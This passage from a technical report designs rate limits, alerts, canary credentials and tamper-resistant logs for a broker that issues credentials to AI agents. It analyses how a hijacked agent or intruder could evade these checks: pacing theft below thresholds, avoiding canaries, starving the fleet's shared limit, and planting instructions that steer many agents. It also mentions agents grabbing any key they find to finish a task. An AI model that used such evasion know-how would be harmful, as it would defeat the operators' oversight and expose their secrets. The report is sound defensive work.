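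The broker therefore also needs limits at higher levels, and a request should have to pass all of them. Suppose 40 people own ten agents each. A limit for each owner, with a capacity of 20 and a refill of 90 an hour, would allow one owner's agents to obtain 110 tokens in an hour instead of 170. A limit for the whole fleet, with a capacity of 200 and a refill of 3,600 an hour, would allow 3,800 instead of 6,800. Normal traffic, at 60 an hour per owner, stays within both limits.

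Owner limits also help against attackers who create many identities. If each session of an agent had its own bucket, an attacker who started 100 sessions would get 500 tokens at once. If the broker instead counts by the user named in the agent's identity, all those sessions share one allowance. An attacker who can register new users can get around this limit, but not the fleet's limit or a limit on each stored secret.

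Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits*, last updated in June 2025, shows how a large public issuer combines levels:

| What Let's Encrypt limits | Capacity | Refill |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts from one IPv4 address | 10 | One every 18 minutes |
| Certificate orders from one account | 300 | One every 36 seconds |
| Certificates for one registered domain, from all accounts together | 50 | One every 202 minutes |
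| Certificates for exactly the same set of names, from all accounts together | 5 | One every 34 hours |

Someone at one address could open ten accounts and place 3,000 orders, but still get no more than 50 certificates at once for example.com. Let's Encrypt suggests adding a name to a certificate as a workaround for the last limit in the table, but the new order counts towards the account and domain limits.

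Let's Encrypt describes the domain limit as 50 certificates every 7 days. By the formula, a full bucket allows 50 at once and almost 50 more as it refills, so close to 100 in the first week. An organisation that wants to issue no more than 50 in any week has to choose *b* and *r* so that the capacity plus a week's refill equals 50, for example a capacity of 10 and a refill of 40 a week.

Revoking a certificate doesn't restore capacity under the rate limit. A broker should follow the same rule for tokens, since otherwise a hijacked agent could copy some data, return its token and request another.

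Let's Encrypt sets these limits to share a free service fairly, and it issues a certificate only after the applicant proves control of every name in it. Its experience shows that layered limits work at large scale, but provides little evidence of how well they limit what a thief can do.

### Limits that an intruder can't switch off

The decision service can limit how many tokens hijacked agents receive, but Hartman defines it as stateless, so another component would have to keep the counts and supply them. An attacker who controls the decision service can ignore those counts. A limit at the issuing service would still hold, but it would break Hartman's rule that this service makes no policy decisions.

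An intruder in the issuing service can ignore both. What still constrains this intruder is the separate service that decrypts the stored secrets. At an assumed 1,000 decryptions a second, the intruder could read all 20,000 secrets in 20 seconds. If the decrypting service allowed only 120 a minute, three times the normal traffic, it would take

20,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 167 minutes,

or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. An organisation that cut off access after 15 minutes would lose up to 1,800 secrets, or 9 per cent, instead of all of them.

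This cap limits how many secrets an intruder can read, but not how many tokens the intruder can create from them. An intruder who decrypts an application's private key for GitHub once can request tokens from GitHub until the organisation replaces the key. The cap also depends on each secret needing its own decryption. If the issuing service keeps decrypted secrets in memory to save time, an intruder can read them there without adding to the count.

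Amazon's KMS has its own limits, but they are far too high for this purpose. AWS's *Request quotas* lists defaults of 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 operations a second, depending on the region, for the type of key a broker would use. Even the lowest quota would let an intruder decrypt the whole store in two seconds. Posta also calls rate limiting a potentially weak throttle because these quotas are high.

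Amazon sets these limits to handle customers' traffic, and it has raised them repeatedly. AWS (2018) announced an increase from 1,200 to 10,000 a second in three regions, applied automatically to customers' accounts. AWS (2024) announced another, from 50,000 to 100,000. An organisation that had relied on the 2018 default to slow a thief would have lost most of that protection without changing anything.

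An operator can't lower the quota for a single key, because each quota covers a whole account in one region. According to AWS's *Quotas*, a customer who wants a lower quota has to open a case with Amazon support. Calls that other Amazon services make for the customer also count, so in a shared account with a low quota, ordinary file encryption could use up the quota and block the broker. Putting the issuing service in its own account would avoid this, because Amazon counts each call against the account that makes it. It's unclear whether Amazon would agree to lower the quota from 10,000 calls a second to 2.

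The cap would work better in a separate grant service like Posta's, which could count the grants it creates and stop at 120 a minute, because an intruder in the issuing service could not change the limit there. In Posta's full design, such an intruder already can't loop through the store, so the cap matters mainly if the gateway is compromised as well. It would also help with agents that have no user logged in. Amazon's own quota of 50 new grants a second is too high to replace this cap, since 20,000 grants would take under seven minutes at that rate.

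An organisation can also keep the key outside Amazon. KMS then sends each operation through a proxy, which the customer can build or buy, according to AWS's *Creating an external key store*. The proxy could enforce the cap, since Securosys' *List of Error Codes* includes an error that such a proxy may return when a caller exceeds its request quota. The organisation would have to keep its own key manager running, and Amazon expects an answer to every request within 250 milliseconds.

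### What Vault can limit

Operators can set such a cap in HashiCorp Vault. HashiCorp's */sys/quotas/rate-limit* describes limits on all of Vault, one section of the store or a single secret, over any chosen interval. If the broker keeps its secrets in Vault on another machine, an operator can limit reads from the section that holds them to, for example, 120 a minute. An intruder in the issuing service can't remove that limit without administrative rights over Vault.

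The real maximum may be higher than the configured one. According to HashiCorp's *Resource quotas*, each Vault server keeps its own count and, by default, counts each client's network address separately. If three servers all answered reads, the intruder could read 360 secrets a minute and finish in 56 minutes, or sooner if they could send requests from several addresses. Vault's paid edition can count by identity instead of address.

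Vault also applies only the most specific limit that matches a request. A limit on one section replaces the limit on the whole store, so an operator can't apply limits for an agent, its owner and the fleet to the same request. Vault's client would be the issuing service anyway, not the 400 agents behind it, so the broker has to enforce those limits itself.

Vault's paid edition can also limit the number of leases, which are Vault's records of the credentials it has issued and when they expire. This caps how many credentials can be live at once. HashiCorp's *Enforce lease count quotas* gives a default of 300,000 for new installations, which the company calls intentionally low. The example broker has about 200 live tokens, far below that default. If Vault issued its tokens, an operator could set the limit to 400, which would allow 80 five-minute tokens a minute, or twice normal traffic.

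All of a cluster's servers share the lease count, so an attacker can't get around this limit by spreading requests across them, as they could with the request limits. But revoking a lease lowers the count, so an attacker who revokes each credential after using it can keep getting new ones. The limit also doesn't apply to root tokens, which have unlimited rights over Vault, so it can't stop an insider who holds one.

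### Bursts, slow theft and blocked agents

Legitimate work comes in bursts, especially when an agent starts other agents and splits a job among them. Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* describes HashiCorp's own pattern for AI agents, which creates credentials on demand for tool calls. Issuance therefore rises with the amount of work.

Suppose an agent starts 20 sub-agents that need three tokens each. If they all share the parent's bucket, they get 5 tokens at once and wait more than four and a half hours for the other 55. If each has its own bucket, the job runs immediately, but a hijacked agent could also start 20 sub-agents to collect 100 tokens. If each has its own bucket but their tokens also count towards the owner's limit, they get 20 tokens at once and the other 40 take about 27 minutes, assuming the owner's other agents are idle.

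For a job that can't wait, the organisation can raise the owner's limit for a set time. The request should come from the system that schedules the work, because a hijacked agent would ask for more tokens whenever it ran out. Let's Encrypt reviews requests for higher limits by hand, which takes a few weeks. Urgent requests to a broker need an answer in minutes, but a quick process gives an attacker a better chance of getting a false request approved.

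An agent that hits its limit may also be broken. Frank writes that nearly half of certificate orders at Let's Encrypt come from "zombie clients", programs that keep requesting certificates but almost never get them, often because a domain has expired. Let's Encrypt now pauses an account's orders for a domain after repeated failures. A broker could do the same for an agent that keeps requesting something that policy doesn't allow.

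A patient attacker can stay under any limit, because the organisation has to set the cap somewhat above its genuine traffic. An intruder in the issuing service who added only 4 decryptions a minute to the normal 40 would read the whole store in about three and a half days. A limit on distinct resources helps more against a hijacked agent. If an agent with access to 50 secrets could use only 10 different ones a day, an attacker would need five days to reach them all, while an agent that usually works with the same few services would rarely reach the limit. In both cases the limit only delays the attacker, and the delay helps the organisation only if an alert goes off.

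An attacker can also use up the limit shared by the whole fleet and stop all the other agents from getting tokens. HashiCorp's *Rate limit quotas* warns that a single application can exhaust a shared limit "purposefully or erroneously", after which nobody else can send requests. A full lease quota also blocks new leases for every client it covers.

Limits on single agents also protect the fleet's shared limit. Without them, a hijacked agent that obtained 100 tokens a second would empty the fleet's bucket of 200 credits in two seconds and could then take nearly every credit that arrived. If each agent is limited, 40 hijacked agents could still empty the bucket for a moment, but it would take more than 200 to keep it empty. This works only if the broker checks the agent's own limit first and takes no credit from the fleet's bucket when it refuses a request. The organisation can also reserve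 part of the fleet's allowance for agents whose work can't stop.

An intruder in the issuing service can use all 120 decryptions a minute that the cap allows, leaving the agents without tokens. The failed requests would make the intrusion easier to notice, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to leave the agents the 40 decryptions a minute they need and can use at most 80.

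## Alerts on bulk and unusual issuance

A rate limit only slows an attacker, so the organisation also needs alerts that bring in staff before the attacker finishes. The main alert is for bulk issuance, when the broker issues more tokens, or tokens for more distinct resources, than the current work explains.

Comparing the number of tokens an agent requests with its workload can distinguish bulk issuance from a busy day, which a token count alone can't do. Suppose an agent that processes expense claims needs three tokens for each claim. If it requests 60 tokens on a day with 20 claims, the number is high but the workload explains it. If it requests 60 tokens on a day with two claims, it needs only six, and the other 54 are unexplained.

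Heavy use of one token doesn't raise the number of tokens issued, so an alert on that number would miss it. A single odd request raises the number by only one. If the expenses agent asks once for access to the payroll database, the warning sign is that this agent has never used that service before.

The number of claims has to come from the system that assigns them. In Hartman's draft, the agent supplies the task's identifier with each request, so a hijacked agent could invent 18 more claims to justify its tokens.

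### What each log entry needs

Hartman specifies a log entry for every request, approval, issuance, use, expiry and revocation. Each entry contains the time, the agent's identity, the decision and who made it, the service, the action, the permission, the token's lifetime, and an identifier that links related entries.

The entry omits the resource, the task and the token's identifier. The agent names the resource and the task in its request, but the log keeps only a hash of that request. An investigator can use the hash to check that a saved copy of the request is genuine, but can't recover the request's contents from the hash. Someone with only this log couldn't tell 100 tokens for one Slack channel from 100 tokens for 100 channels.

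The agent's identity causes trouble too. Hartman's format for it includes a user and a session but no lasting name for the agent, so each new session looks like a new agent with no history. A more useful entry would contain these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, session and owner | Counting at each level, and building a history longer than one session |
| Service, action and resource | Counting distinct resources and spotting new ones |
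| Stored secret used | Comparing tokens with decryptions |
| Permission and lifetime, as requested and as granted | Spotting tokens that are unusually broad or long-lived |
| Decision and reason, including refusals | Spotting agents that test what policy allows |
| Hash of the token | Finding the token in an outside service's log, and revoking it |
| Task, and its state at that moment | Counting tokens per task, and spotting tokens for cancelled work |

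The entry shouldn't contain the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use it.

No single component can write the whole record. The decision service can log requests and refusals, the issuing service can log tokens, and the KMS can log decryptions. In the issuing model, the broker can't write Hartman's "use" entries because the agent calls the outside service directly.

The organisation can also check separate records against each other. In the 400-agent example, decisions, decryptions and tokens should each run at about 40 a minute. The patient intruder from the previous section, who adds 4 decryptions a minute, stays under every limit, but the KMS log would contain 240 decryptions an hour with no matching token. The intruder could hide them by writing false token entries, but those entries would have no matching decision. This check fails if the issuing service keeps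 decrypted secrets in memory, since one decryption could then serve many tokens.

### Six signals and their innocent causes

A monitoring program can compute these signals from the log. It should have permission to read the log but not to change it or issue tokens.

| Signal | A possible attack | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests from one agent in an hour | An attacker collecting tokens quickly | A large job, or a program stuck in a loop |
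| Many distinct resources in a day | An attacker working through everything the agent can reach | An audit or a data migration |
| First request by this agent for this service | An attacker exploring | A new kind of task |
| Unusually broad permission | A token for 30 repositories instead of one | A change that affects many repositories |
| Many refusals | An attacker testing the policy | A recent policy change |
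| Similar requests from many agents | One attacker steering all of them | A software update |

Every signal can have an innocent cause, so the organisation has to decide how many false alerts it can investigate. Hartman's minimal version omits most of these signals. It includes canary credentials and a log. The second tier adds comparison with past behaviour, and the third adds correlation across agents.

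### Choosing a threshold

Suppose each of the 400 agents makes requests independently, at a steady average of 6 an hour. The number of requests in an hour then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing *k* or more is

P(*k* or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−6) · 6^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to i = *k* − 1.

Running 400 agents around the clock gives 9,600 agent-hours a day, each of which can produce a false alert. The last column below assumes an attacker adds ten requests an hour to a hijacked agent's usual six.

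| Alert at | False alerts | Chance of catching the attacker in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 requests or more | About 193 a day | 87 per cent |
| 16 or more | About 5 a day | 53 per cent |
| 18 or more | About one every two days | 34 per cent |
| 20 or more | About one in 20 days | 19 per cent |

At a threshold of 16, staff would investigate about 1,800 false alerts a year. If attackers hijacked one agent a year, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real, and staff might well stop reading the alerts. At a threshold of 20, there would be about 18 false alerts a year, but an attacker working at this pace for one hour would avoid triggering an alert four times out of five. An attacker who continued for eight hours would have about an 81 per cent chance of triggering one.

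A rate limit can prevent an alert from ever going off. The token bucket in the worked example grants at most 17 tokens in an hour, so an alert set at 20 would never go off if it counted only issued tokens. The alert has to count refused requests as well. It should count retries of the same refused request only once, because otherwise a harmless program that retried every minute would reach the threshold in 20 minutes.

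These figures probably understate false alerts, because real traffic comes in bursts. Suppose the agents still average 6 requests an hour, but make 12 an hour for half the day and none for the other half. An alert at 20 would then produce about 102 false alerts a day instead of one in 20 days. Raising the threshold to 30 would cut that to about one every three weeks, but would let an attacker make more requests without triggering an alert.

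A threshold based on the agent's tasks works better. A job that starts 20 sub-agents with three tokens each needs 60 tokens, and the scheduling system can report this before the requests arrive. The alert then goes off only when an agent requests more tokens than its tasks should need.

### The thief who keeps the usual pace

A thief who replaces a hijacked agent's ordinary requests with their own, at the same 6 an hour, escapes both the limit and the alert on volume. The number of distinct resources requested is a better signal here. Suppose the agent has access to 50 stored secrets but normally uses five of them. If the thief requests a different secret each time, an alert at 11 distinct secrets in a day would go off after an hour and 50 minutes, when the thief has tried 11 of the 50.

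An alert on every first-time pairing of agent and service would fire sooner but produce more false alerts. If each of the 400 agents started using one new service a month for legitimate reasons, there would be about 13 false alerts a day. The organisation can reduce that number by limiting the alert to sensitive services or by requiring a second signal, such as an unusually broad permission.

New agents have no history, so every service they request looks new. Hartman acknowledges this learning period as a remaining risk. Until an agent has a record of its own, the organisation can compare it with other agents that do the same job. The organisation should also be careful about which requests it uses to build that record, because if an attacker hijacks an agent in its first week, a program that learns automatically will treat the attacker's requests as normal.

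Requests that look harmless one at a time can stand out when many agents make them. At one new pairing per agent per month, the whole fleet produces about 0.56 an hour. If these occurred independently, five or more would fall in the same hour only about once in 150 days. An attacker who planted instructions in a document that every agent reads could cause far more than five requests in an hour by having 40 agents each ask once for the same database. A legitimate change, such as an administrator connecting 40 agents to a new service, could do the same, so the monitoring program needs information about planned changes.

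Hartman also warns that an attacker can combine the narrow permissions of several agents. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records. A monitoring program could look for a read by one agent followed by a message from another, but agents that work together routinely do this, so this signal would probably produce more false alerts than any other here.

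None of these signals helps if the attacker uses the agent's familiar services at its usual pace. For example, a defender could detect fraudulent email sent this way only from the content of the messages.

### Alerts from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

The three largest cloud companies offer some of these alerts. As of May 2026, Microsoft built a baseline of normal activity for each agent that logged in through its identity platform. Its alerts covered spikes in logins, access to unfamiliar resources, and failed attempts to reach resources the agent wasn't allowed to use. These correspond to the volume, first-time pairing and refusal signals above. Microsoft still labelled the alerts a preview in June.

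Microsoft ran all of its agent alerts offline, after the event, so an attacker could have used a five-minute token and discarded it before the alert appeared. An administrator can mark a flagged agent as safe, after which the system avoids flagging similar activity. This reduces noise, but a mistaken or dishonest administrator could hide an attack this way.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes near-real-time alerts for agents running on Google's own platform. They cover excessive permission denials and suspicious token generation, and a separate program detects commands that search the agent's container for keys. The token alerts are triggered more by specific unusual events than by volume. The alert in Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* is triggered when an agent generates an access token for another service account, and a similar Google Cloud alert covers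 agents that generate identity tokens across projects. Google rates both as low severity by default, so an organisation that acts only on severe alerts would miss them.

Amazon's GuardDuty uses a machine-learning model to flag unusual requests. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the model uses factors such as who made the request, where it came from, and which function it called. One alert covers reading secrets from Amazon's secrets store. It could catch a thief who uses stolen credentials from a new location, but it seems less likely to catch an intruder inside the issuing service, whose requests would have the usual function, location and identity. AWS also doesn't list KMS decryption among the functions this alert covers, so it wouldn't cover a broker that keeps its secrets in its own database, as Posta's does.

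AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes a newer set of alerts, with baselines for calls to language models but not for issuing credentials. One of its rules is still useful to a broker. GuardDuty raises an alert about an unusually large amount of text passing through a model only if other signals are unusual too.

Amazon and Microsoft publicly describe the accuracy of their alerts in relative terms. Amazon's security blog said that a set of anomaly alerts announced in 2021 produced over 50 per cent fewer alerts on average than its earlier ones. Without the starting number, a customer can't work out how many false alerts to expect, and fewer alerts could also mean more missed attacks. Microsoft says that its alert for unusual tokens, which covers login sessions rather than tokens that a broker issues to agents, is still noisier than normal despite recent improvements. Hartman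 reports no tests of the signals he recommends.

An organisation therefore has to measure its own false-alert and detection rates. It can run its rules on several weeks of old logs to count false alerts, then have a test agent behave like a thief and count how often the rules detect it. The false-alert count will be slightly too high if the old logs contain a real attack, and the detection rate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

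### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a planted credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alert. Because it needs no baseline of normal activity, it works from the first day. Where the organisation puts it determines which attackers it catches.

A canary in the broker's store can catch an intruder who reads through the records. If a fraction *f* of the records are canaries and the intruder picks *m* records at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

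1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If one record in every 100 were a canary, an intruder who read 300 records would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Reading that many would take 75 minutes at the slow rate of 4 decryptions a minute, compared with about three and a half days for the whole store. The KMS should raise the alert, because an intruder in the issuing service could suppress an alert raised there. The list of canaries should be kept outside that service for the same reason.

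A canary can also be a working login at an outside service, with no useful permissions. Such a canary catches a thief who copies the stored secrets and tries them elsewhere, even if the thief never contacts the broker again. The AI agents that Amazon observed in October 2026 tested and graded stolen keys, so a canary that looked valuable would probably have exposed them.

A canary in the agent's environment, such as a fake key in a configuration file, can catch a hijacked agent that searches for credentials. The canary won't catch an attacker who asks the broker only for credentials the agent normally uses.

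Some attackers can avoid canaries. An insider who helped plant them knows which records to leave alone. An intruder who waits for genuine requests and copies each secret as it passes will never read a canary, because no genuine request needs one.

Hartman's description of canary use as an "immediate and unambiguous indicator of compromise" is too strong where agents are involved, because an agent trying to finish a task may use any key it finds, even when there is no attacker. Backup and key-rotation programs may also read every record in the store, including canaries. The organisation has to exempt those programs by identity and schedule, and an attacker who took one over could then read the canaries unnoticed. Even so, a canary should produce far fewer false alerts than a volume threshold.

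### Comparing use with issuance

The broker's log can't show when someone uses a copied secret or forges credentials with a signing key, so the organisation has to collect the outside services' logs and look for calls with no matching entry in the broker's records. The forged Microsoft tokens of 2023 were first discovered in this kind of service log.

The simplest rule is to raise an alert whenever someone uses a stored secret from a network address other than the issuing service's, since only that service should ever use one. The organisation doesn't need a list of tokens to apply this rule. It detects a thief who uses a stolen copy or an insider who took one home, but it misses an intruder working from inside the issuing service, because the address is correct.

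For issued tokens, the monitoring program compares the hash of each token in the outside service's log with the hashes in the broker's log:

- If a token has no record of issue, someone may have forged it, or an intruder may have created it without logging it.
- If a token has a record but someone uses it from two distant addresses, a thief may have copied it.
- If nobody uses a token, the task may have failed, or an attacker may be collecting tokens for later.

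A hijacked agent passes this comparison, because the broker really did issue its tokens.

The comparison should match records by token, not by call. If each token serves 50 calls, the example's agents make 2.88 million calls a day with 57,600 tokens. If one record in 10,000 is missing or damaged, matching by call would produce 288 false mismatches a day, while matching by token would produce about six. The program also has to wait for late entries before it reports a mismatch.

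Outside services are the weak point because some give customers no log, deliver it hours late, or don't identify the token behind each call. For those services, the organisation can still check network addresses if the log includes them, or use the proxy model, in which every call passes through the broker.

### DigiNotar's compromised logs

In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar and its logs. The Dutch company issued certificates, the credentials websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Black Tulip* (2012) is the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated.

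The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight of those servers. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM, but whoever controlled the server could use any key that staff had activated.

The false certificates came in bursts. One server issued 198 in four hours on the evening of 10 July, then 124 on 18 July and 124 on 20 July. A second server issued 85 on 10 July. The bursts appeared in the servers' logs, so even a simple alert on volume might have caught the first one. However, the logging program ran on the same servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights and could have stopped it.

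The logs had gaps of about eight hours on one server and six and a half on another, and the intruder had deleted database records. DigiNotar's software signed blocks of log entries so that staff could detect changes, but the files on either side of both gaps passed this check because signatures can't reveal entries that the program never wrote. Fox-IT concluded that suspicious entries were some evidence of what the intruder had done, but that nothing could be inferred from their absence.

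DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic check that compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records. The check found a mismatch. While it was broken, the intruder had nine days to issue certificates undetected. This is the comparison of issuance with work described at the start of this section, and it succeeded because the records of the work were in a separate system.

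DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found but missed one that covered Google's websites. It needed the certificate's serial number to revoke it, but the log entries didn't include serial numbers, and this one survived only in a deleted database file. From early August an attacker used the certificate to impersonate Google, almost entirely against users in Iran. About 300,000 internet addresses had checked the certificate's status by the time DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it makes an extra check on Google's own certificates, and a user posted its warning on a support forum. Hartman's log format has a similar gap because it doesn't record which token each entry concerns.

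DigiNotar's logs could have revealed the intrusion on the first evening, because they recorded the queries browsers can send to check whether a certificate is still valid. At 20:34 on 10 July, someone queried a serial number for which Fox-IT later found no certificate. DigiNotar's server replied that the certificate was good, because the standard response at the time treated unknown numbers as valid. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server on 1 September to report every number missing from its administrative records as revoked.

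That change had a weakness too. Fox-IT thought the certificate software might be able to create a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one. This is a reason for a broker to record a hash of each token, since the issuing service could give two different tokens the same number.

### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

DigiNotar's experience, like the Vault flaw, supports Hartman's requirement to keep the log out of the broker's control. Each service sends its log entries, as it creates them, to a separate system with write-once storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. An intruder who takes over the issuing service at noon can't remove what it logged that morning. Hartman also requires the broker to stop issuing tokens if the log is unavailable, so an intruder can't disable the log and then issue unrecorded tokens through the normal process.

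Whoever controls the log system might still alter the log. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable because each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, as in a TPM's startup record. Changing one old entry therefore changes every hash after it.

An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, so the organisation has to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. If the log system sends its latest hash to an independent system every minute, the intruder can rewrite only the entries since the last copy without being caught. At 32 bytes each, the copies take up about 46 kilobytes a day. Hartman describes the log as hash-chained, but his list of features includes hash chaining only in the most advanced version. Independent copies of the hash reduce the risk he says remains, which is that both the broker and the log are compromised.

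Write-once storage and hash chaining cannot restore an entry that the issuing service never sent. The organisation can detect a complete stop in logging, because a broker that issues 40 tokens a minute should almost never go a minute without a log entry. A broker that issues fewer tokens can write a test entry every minute so that a gap is obvious. If an intruder omits only a few entries, the organisation has to find the omissions by comparing the log with the records of decryptions and token use.

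Certificate Transparency applies the same ideas to website certificates. Issuers submit certificates to public logs that use linked hashes, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without signed receipts from those logs. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never ordered. An organisation could build something similar for its broker by publishing a hash of each token to an independent log and having its own services reject tokens without a receipt. The organisation can't make GitHub or Slack check for receipts, so it still has to compare the logs afterwards for outside services.

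## Alerts on issuance after cancellation

A broker should never issue a token for work that has already ended, so a single such token is enough to justify an alert. An alert on volume is harder to set because a busy day can look like an attack.

Cancellation here means the recorded end of something a token depends on, whether someone stopped it or it ran to completion. Four things can end:

| What ends | Example | Where the record is | Tokens the broker should stop issuing |
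|---|---|---|---|
| A task | A manager stops an expense report | The scheduling system | Those for that task |
| An agent | The organisation retires the expenses agent | The register of agents | All of that agent's |
| A user's grant | Alice withdraws her agents' access to her GitHub account | GitHub, or the broker's store | Those that rely on her GitHub permission |
| An account | Alice leaves the company | The login system | All those issued on her behalf |

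A broker that relies only on the scheduling system would keep issuing tokens to Alice's agents after she left, until someone closed their tasks.

An organisation can also cancel an agent's permissions for a single step of a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that does this for a coding agent. In its example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another, and it gets a handle for the second file when it reaches that step. Once the step closes, the system refuses the handle as stale, but the agent can still work on the first file.

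### Late use and late issuance

Suppose staff at the 400-agent organisation cancel 200 tasks a day, and each agent works on one task at a time. Three kinds of activity can follow a cancellation.

After a task is cancelled, the agent may still use a token that the broker correctly issued to it earlier. The organisation has 200 live tokens among 400 agents, so each cancelled task leaves an average of 0.5 live tokens, or about 100 a day in total.

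The broker may already be creating a token when the cancellation arrives. If creation takes two seconds, an agent that makes 6 requests an hour has a token in progress for 12 seconds of each hour. About one cancellation in 300 would arrive during that time, or two every three days at 200 cancellations a day.

The broker may also start to create a token after the cancellation. No legitimate work explains this, so a single case is enough for an alert. The organisation needs no record of normal behaviour to detect it, so the alert works from an agent's first day. An alert that covered all three kinds of activity would go off about 100 times a day because of leftover tokens.

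The monitoring program needs a reliable link from each token to everything it depends on. If the log doesn't show which task a token was for, the program can't detect that the task had ended. A token with no recorded task should therefore raise its own alert.

### The alert rule

The rule compares two times:

issue time > cancellation time + *d*

The issue time is when the issuing service starts creating the token, so a token already being created at cancellation doesn't count as issued after it. If a token depends on several things, such as a task, an agent and a user's account, the cancellation time is when the first of them ended.

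The allowance *d* covers two innocent causes of a late token. The decision service may work from a slightly outdated copy of the task records, and the clocks of the two systems may disagree. If the copy is never more than 30 seconds old and the clocks never differ by more than one second, *d* is 31 seconds.

Some tokens issued after cancellation fall within the allowance and don't trigger an alert. An agent at its usual pace requests about 0.05 tokens in 31 seconds, so 200 cancellations a day would let through about ten such tokens. A hijacked agent that reacted at once could take the five tokens its rate limit allows in a burst. The organisation can list these tokens and revoke them where the outside service permits it, but they don't show that anything is broken.

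Waiting for human approval can make the task information much older. In Hartman's draft, an approver has five minutes by default to answer a request. If the decision service checks the task at 9:59 and the approver approves the request at 10:03, the broker could issue a token for a task cancelled at 10:00. Raising *d* to more than five minutes would avoid the alert but hide real failures. It would be better to check the task again after the approver answers.

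Some alerts will still be false. If a user cancels a task and restarts it under the same identifier, every later token will appear to break the rule, so a restarted task should get a new identifier. The scheduling system might also record a cancellation late but give it an earlier time, so that tokens issued in between appear to break the rule. But each of these alerts points to a particular fault that staff can fix, whereas a false alert on volume may mean only that an agent had a lot to do.

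The monitoring program should take cancellation times directly from the systems that record them. If it relied on the broker's copy and a cancellation message never reached the broker, the broker would keep issuing tokens and the monitoring program would not detect the problem.

### From cancellation to the last possible use

Suppose someone cancels a task at 10:00:00. The broker's task records can be 30 seconds old, its tokens last 5 minutes, and the outside service remembers for 60 seconds that a token was valid. Leaving aside clock error and the time needed to create a token, access can continue as follows:

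| Time | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The scheduling system records the cancellation |
| 10:00:30 | The broker issues a last token from its old copy of the records |
| 10:05:30 | That token expires |
| 10:06:30 | The outside service's memory of the token runs out, and it refuses further calls |

The latest a token can be used is therefore the cancellation time plus the age of the records, the token lifetime and the service's cache time. A service that checks the expiry time on every call would stop accepting the token at 10:05:30.

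The broker can reduce the first delay by asking the scheduling system for the task's state before it issues each token. It can reduce the second by issuing shorter tokens:

| Arrangement | Last token issued | Last possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Records up to 30 seconds old, 5-minute tokens | 10:00:30 | 10:06:30 |
| Fresh check, 5-minute tokens | 10:00:00 | 10:06:00 |
| Records up to 30 seconds old, 60-second tokens | 10:00:30 | 10:02:30 |
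| Fresh check, 60-second tokens | 10:00:00 | 10:02:00 |

A fresh check shortens an attacker's access by only 30 seconds out of six and a half minutes. It mainly improves the alert, because *d* falls from 31 seconds to one. Shorter tokens would shorten access more, but an agent that works for five minutes would need five tokens instead of one. The broker might then have to issue up to 12,000 tokens an hour, and the limit of 12 an hour for each agent would be far too low.

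A fresh check adds little delay. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that makes 6 requests an hour waits an extra 0.12 seconds per hour. The effect on availability is larger, because the broker now depends on the scheduling system for every token. If that system works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the agents make about 1,700 requests during those 43 minutes. The broker could fall back on a copy of the records no more than 30 seconds old, which would cover brief interruptions but not a long outage.

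Outside services must also choose between checking tokens offline and online. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write that revocation is extremely hard or impossible if a service validates tokens entirely offline. An online check makes revocation easier but adds a network step, and they think the delay is acceptable in most cases.

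Even a fresh check leaves a short gap, because someone may cancel the task just after it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) closes a similar gap for commands to physical devices. Its system rechecks each command immediately before the command takes effect, using the same lock as incoming stop commands, so a recheck and a stop command can't happen at once. If a broker did this, it would refuse to issue a token once the task had been cancelled. If the cancellation came after the token was issued, the broker would have a record of the token and could try to revoke it. However, a cancellation might have to wait a second or two while a service such as GitHub finished creating a token.

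In the proxy model, the broker can check the task's state on every call, so the agent's access ends within 30 seconds even if the broker uses the old copy.

### What Hartman's broker would have to add

As specified, Hartman's broker couldn't enforce or monitor the rule. His draft doesn't list the task's state among the inputs to the approval decision, so the broker would approve a request for a cancelled task if the agent normally made such requests.

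The agent's request contains a task identifier, but it is part of the justification, which Hartman wants kept for investigations after an incident. His log has event types for a credential's expiry and revocation but none for the cancellation of a task, agent or account.

An agent's one-hour identity certificate may still be valid after the agent is cancelled, so the broker needs a separate record of which agents have ended.

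Hartman rates failure to spread revocations as a high-severity threat. He argues that immediate revocation across independent services is impossible in practice, and that services that cache their decisions will always lag somewhat. His main remedy is very short-lived tokens. He also mentions "three configurable revocation strategies" but doesn't describe them. All of this concerns tokens that agents already hold, not the creation of new ones.

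To support the alert, the broker would need several additions:

- The decision service receives the current state of the task, agent, grant and account as inputs to each approval.
- The scheduling system supplies or signs the task identifier, so a hijacked agent can't name someone else's live task.
- Each issuance entry lists everything the token depends on, including any parent task, and when the broker last checked each item.
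- Each cancellation gets its own log entry, with the time, the item that ended and the system that recorded it.

The broker should log refusals for cancelled tasks too. A refusal means that the check worked, but also that some program is still running after its task ended.

Hartman's emergency access would bypass a check in the decision service, but the alert would still work because he requires the log to record emergency access too.

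### Programs that continue after a stop command

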